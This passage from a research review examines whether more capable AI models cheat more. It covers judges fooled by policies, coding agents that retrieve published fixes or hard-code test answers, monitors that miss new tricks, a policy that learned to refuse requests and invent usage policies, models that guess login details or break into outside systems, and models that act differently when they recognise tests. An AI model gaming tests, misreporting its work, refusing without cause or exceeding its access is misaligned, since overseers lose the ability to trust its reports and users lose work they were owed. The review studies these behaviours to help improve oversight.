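| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The results under the weaker judges show clear negative scaling. The same policy finished at 32% when the reward was true correctness, so the training method alone doesn't explain the falls. The exploits were simple. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a fluent solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

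Every judge in the table is larger than the policy, so a collapse doesn't require a positive evaluator gap. The gap could still matter if policies took longer to fool judges with a bigger lead. Wang compared the small policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy, but was fooled 3.5 times sooner by Wang's main threshold and 2.6 times sooner by a lower one. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the judge's eventual loss of accuracy correlated at −0.69 with its initial ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and at −0.30 with its lead over the policy.

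Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, particularly because better judges also tend to have bigger leads over the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many problems as the policy could. It did no worse than a larger judge of similar initial accuracy. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a policy is much more capable than its judge. They also show that size is a poor measure of a judge's quality, since the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong solutions.

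*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A 120-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold score, and smaller judges learned to imitate it. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the policies trained against them overoptimized in the familiar way. Training against a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning produced a policy with a much higher gold score than training against a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not. Raychev and colleagues found the reverse for stories, so reasoning isn't a reliable remedy.

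The high gold scores were also misleading. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that each request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave these responses high scores, even though they are far more capable than the policy and it wasn't trained directly against either of them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark.

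### Shared errors

One possible explanation is that the small judge had acquired the large one's weaknesses in training. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges worked well, as measured by the gold score, only if they had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. A policy that exploits such a judge may therefore also be exploiting gpt-oss-120b.

Goel and colleagues study this kind of overlap more generally in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measure how often models make the same mistakes, and find that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. They also find that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

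The overlap between a judge's errors and the model's can matter more than the gap in their accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a judge approves an answer if it would have chosen the same one. A judge that is right 90% of the time, but errs only where the model errs, approves 10 of the model's 20 wrong answers. A judge that is right 80% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, approves 4. The weaker judge also rejects 16 correct answers, but 94% of the answers it approves are correct, compared with 89% for the stronger judge.

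A model that judges itself has no evaluator gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model served as both policy and judge for school mathematics, and its scores still became inflated in three of five training runs. The exploit also worked on a smaller Qwen judge, which accepted 35% of wrong answers before training and 62% and 64% in two of the inflated runs.

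When the same Qwen judge had to solve each problem before seeing the proposed answer, it accepted 1% or less of the answers. Only the order of its work had changed, not its capability. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem itself, so it offers little protection against a model far more capable than its judge.

### Coding agents and their tests

A test suite checks a fixed list of behaviours, however capable the agent is. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that coding agents can now produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can verify them, and that no fixed reward function can stay effective as agents improve. Rogero also expects verification to become a bottleneck, but cites the same paper as support.

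The team trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning, using tests as the reward, once with a monitor and once without. The monitor read the record of each attempt and penalized suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix online. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined new attempts and added any new tricks it found to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. "Clean" means the attempt passed the tests without triggering the monitor.

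| Training | Passed the tests | Passed and clean |
|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at test results would choose the agent with fewer clean solutions. In the run without the monitor, the share of clean solutions also fell sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high. This looks like negative scaling, but the monitor used in training also defines which solutions are clean, so a solution that uses a trick it doesn't detect counts as clean. An agent that looked up the answer might also have been able to solve the task without doing so.

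The experiment supports updating the evaluator during training, but it doesn't establish that every fixed reward must eventually fail. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable and cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem doesn't prove this. The tests failed because they checked only the finished code, not because they lacked intelligence. The cheating was visible in the record of how the agent had produced the code.

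Giving judges better evidence also helped with web pages. When judges saw only source code and screenshots, agents wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. They stopped when judges worked from recordings of the pages in use.

The gap between evaluator and model may be wider for human reviewers than for automated ones, because humans have less time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of developers who use AI coding tools don't trust the output. Less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents produce. These self-reports don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

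### When checking is easier than producing

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it judges. People can check a completed sudoku that they couldn't have solved, and computer-checked proofs extend this to very hard problems. *Vero* (2026) asks coding agents to write software and to prove, in the Lean proof language, that it meets its specification. Lean checks each step mechanically, so it rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is. *Vero* counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every part of the specification, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by proving the easy parts. The specification is still a proxy, since even a perfect proof shows only that the program does what someone wrote down, which may not be what they wanted.

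Where no such checker exists, a weaker judge can specialize or get help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have found that feedback from a small, specialized verifier can improve a much stronger model. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trains a small model to check individual steps of a coding agent's work. In a preliminary study, checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, worked better than checking at regular intervals. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who consulted an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone. But that assistant had not been trained on these people's approval, and Wen and colleagues show how such training can undo the benefit.

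Evaluators also improve as models do. The Qwen team asked four models to pick the best of up to four generated code repositories, and compared their choices with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best one 70% of the time, Qwen 3.7 Plus 67%, its predecessor Qwen 3.6 Plus 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55%. Better instructions helped about as much as a better model, raising one Qwen evaluator from 58% to 67%. But the models that were better at ranking were not noticeably better at filtering. When each model had to pass or reject repositories, the ones it passed had almost the same average test score whichever model did the judging.

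Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that updating the evaluator alongside the model can leave the two with shared blind spots instead of removing them, as each adapts to the other. New evidence from outside the pair, such as hidden tests or a judge from a different model family, is then more useful than another round of updates to both.

Whether the gap widens depends on how quickly each side improves at its own task. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, gains in general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so oversight would get easier if both improved together. The exception was Backdoor Code, the game closest to what coding agents do.

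## Comparisons of released models of different capability

Comparisons of released models cover a much wider range of ability than most training experiments and involve systems that people use. But two released models usually differ in size, training data, training method and developer, so a difference in cheating may not be due to capability. Their results also conflict. In a September 2026 review for MIRI, Rogero concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed.

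### Where stronger models cheat more

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. Cursor ran several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench covering several programming languages, under two conditions. In the standard condition, agents could look for the published fix on the internet or in the project's history. In the sealed condition, Cursor removed the history and blocked almost all network access. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, with the Opus models at maximum reasoning effort and the GPT models at the highest effort that Cursor lists for them.

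| Model | Standard | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |

The gap between the standard and sealed scores grew with each version of Opus, but not between the two GPT models. From Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0, so real skill also improved and there was no negative scaling. Someone who trusted the standard score would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 2.5, but would still have been right to prefer the newer model.

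Cursor also had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, without telling the agent which attempts had passed. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of them and searched the project's history for it in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix, but sealing the environment lowered the score only from 87.1% to 73.0%. If sealing didn't affect the other successes, Opus could solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The share of successes that involve cheating can therefore be much larger than the share that depend on it.

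Sealing the environment lowered Composer's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20.7 points, the largest drop of any model in the audit, although Composer was weaker than Opus 4.8. Cursor, which makes Composer, has a commercial interest in these comparisons and promotes its own private benchmark, but it published this result, which was unfavorable to Composer. Sealing the environment may have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, so cheating may not account for the whole drop.

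The exception for GPT models did not hold for a newer model. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language-model judges to audit 3,810 passing runs for Scale AI, a company that publishes AI benchmarks. The judges recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an exploit relevant to its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, violations rose from 2% of 104 tasks for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any GPT model in Cursor's table. For Anthropic's models, they rose from 24% of 49 tasks for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. Most of the newer models' violations were on tasks where the older models hadn't cheated. Of the two GPT models, only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 of the tasks, and only GPT-5.1 cheated on one.

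Unlike the audits by Cursor and Scale AI, in which models could often solve the tasks honestly, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tasks that models could pass only by cheating. Zhong et al. changed the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a program to report that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5, the strongest of eight models, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

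These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under a stricter one. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and call for a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, which started at 50%, so GPT-5 went from cheating more than Opus 4.1 to cheating less. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) notes that in many of the supposed cheats, the model corrected a faulty test. The instructions forbade this, but some users might welcome it.

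METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has also found that cheating rates vary with the task. Luo and colleagues cite METR's 2025 figures for o3, which cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. The agent could see the scoring code in RE-Bench, which may explain part of the difference. The detection methods also differed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that staff read every run in the three RE-Bench task families where high scores had revealed cheating, but used another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs. Both methods produced many false alarms.

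Gabor and colleagues cite METR as finding that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs across both sets, or 2.3%. That combined rate depends on how many runs came from each set, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 cheated less than o3.

METR's later findings are more alarming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The same model gained almost nothing from leaked answers in Cursor's audit, so neither figure describes a fixed trait. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its main set of software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR did not consider the results a reliable measure of the model's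 ability.

### Where stronger models do better

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In its 30 tasks, coding agents build whole programs, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The reward hacking gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that ranked higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps.

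Much of this gap may not be gaming. If every model passes about 97% of the visible tests, the gap is 97 minus the hidden score, and a smaller gap shows only that stronger models write better software. An honest programmer of limited skill would have a large gap too. Zhao and colleagues argue that a gap reflects gaming because the hidden tests add no new requirements. But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature without the shared structure needed to combine them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say this kind of failure isn't deliberate.

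They also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which helps to show whether the agents lacked skill or feedback. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had the skill but had lacked feedback. On the C compiler task the gap widened by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the agents lacked the skill.

The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. During one search, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a program containing a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The new program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

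Longer search didn't reliably close the gap in other runs either, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to the paper, agents tried to speed up small pieces of GPU code. The gap between their success rates on the speed test and in realistic workloads grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its 90th percentile rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, the increase in the gap from task length could cancel out the benefit of greater skill.

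Gabor and colleagues tested whether cheating changed over time by giving agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. They found no significant overall trend across models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but cheating fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as these became more capable. They caution that the newer models also solved more of the problems, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

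Other results from the same paper support this caution. On nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, wrote expected answers directly into its program on four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the other 145. Claude Sonnet 4, running in Anthropic's tool, did so on three of the nine and 2.1% of the others. The rates also depend on how cheating is defined. If it includes partial solutions that work only because of patterns in the tests, Sonnet 4's rate on the 145 ordinary problems rises from 2.1% to 22.8%.

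### Similar ability, different rates

For the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to search a large log for certain records, but a nearby folder contains a list of them. Thaman also wrote harder versions with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same shortcuts. The table shows six of the models.

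| Model | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard versions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks completed and cheating is about 0.26. The completion figures include tasks on which a model cheated, so they measure skill imperfectly, but they are little evidence that skill determines how often a model cheats.

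DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks but cheated over 20 times as often. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks and agrees with the results from the before-and-after training pairs described earlier. However, all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman also found that, within other companies' ranges, the models that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more. That evidence is weaker because companies seldom publish enough about their training for anyone to check how Thaman classified the models.

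When Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. As with Opus 4.8 in Cursor's audit, the models could complete most tasks without cheating.

Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, though the increases for the Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant individually. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may therefore still cheat on difficult ones.

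### Why the comparisons disagree

Task difficulty can change which of two models cheats more often, even when both are equally willing to cheat. As an invented example, suppose that both cheat only when they can't solve a task honestly and notice an exploit. The weaker model notices an exploit in 10% of the tasks it can't solve, and the stronger one in 50%.

| Tasks | Weaker model solves | Weaker model cheats | Stronger model solves | Stronger model cheats |
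|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Hard | 40% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Impossible | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

The stronger model cheats less on easy tasks because it seldom gets stuck, and more on hard or impossible ones because it is better at finding exploits. This would explain why cheating generally rose with capability in *ImpossibleBench* but fell among Anthropic's reasoning models on contest problems that they were increasingly able to solve. It doesn't explain Cursor's audit, where Opus 4.8 looked up many answers it could have worked out. The earlier comparison between the effort of solving a task honestly and the effort of exploiting it fits that case better, because finding a published fix often takes less effort than writing one.

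The trend also depends on how a benchmark can be cheated, and a single way to cheat can make it steep. Across the five benchmarks that Luo and colleagues audited, 84 of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations consisted of reading the answer in a project's history. A benchmark that didn't allow this would have shown a much smaller rise in violations. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from its environments, but Cursor's copies predated the change.

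A stronger agent may find openings that the designers missed. Luo and colleagues blocked the recorded route to one hidden test and confirmed that the old exploit no longer worked. In seven new attempts, one agent found another copy of the test elsewhere in the environment. Rogero describes security incidents in 2026 in which models broke into outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on tests. These incidents show how far a capable agent may go to create an opportunity, but they don't provide a rate for comparing models.

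Developers also train models not to cheat. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cheating rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks, while the older and less capable 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9%. If developers improve this training with each release, a comparison by release date will combine the effects of training and capability. A falling rate then doesn't show that capability reduces cheating, since a more capable model without the extra training might have cheated more.

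Changing a model's instructions gives some information about its inclination to cheat, because instructions can change its behaviour without changing its abilities. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 tests in which a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and rose to 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These results contrast with the fall in GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% in *ImpossibleBench*. A model that stops cheating when told to may still cheat without that instruction.

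Most of these comparisons can't show negative scaling, because they count cheating without measuring how much useful work the model would otherwise have done. Cursor's sealed scores come closest, and they rose with each version of Opus. But they come from bugs with known fixes, and nearly all the other comparisons also concern programming. Where nobody can run a hidden test, a more capable model might do better or worse.

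### The models of autumn 2026

Cheating fell sharply in the newest models Luo and colleagues audited. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5.1 had violations on 11% of the tasks it passed, and GPT-6 Astra had none on the 96 it passed. Selection could explain part of the fall, because the audit covers only tasks a model passed, and a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the change to better alignment, because the runs may have differed in whether agents could reach the project history and the internet.

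Even if the leaks were closed, the results provide some evidence about the models' skill. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on 71, so the newer model apparently solved most of those 71 without cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13, so part of Fable 5's score had depended on cheating.

Developers' own tests also suggest that rates of cheating have fallen. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged cheating lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to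 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%. The newer model followed the instruction more reliably, which suggests that the models differ in inclination as well as ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model succeeded in cheating in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. Despite this low overall rate, the model learned to guess login details during training because some computer-use environments mistakenly rewarded it for doing so, and the habit spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

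Low cheating rates may also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

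The post describes a few days' work, and peralice calls the results tentative. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to detect, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and the runs looked at first like grader mistakes. Fable 5.2 also still exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice concludes that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the change is in how it behaves when a test is easy to recognise.

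Anthropic's measurements also suggest that its models increasingly recognise tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model cheat less, the model could cheat more often in ordinary use than the tests suggest.
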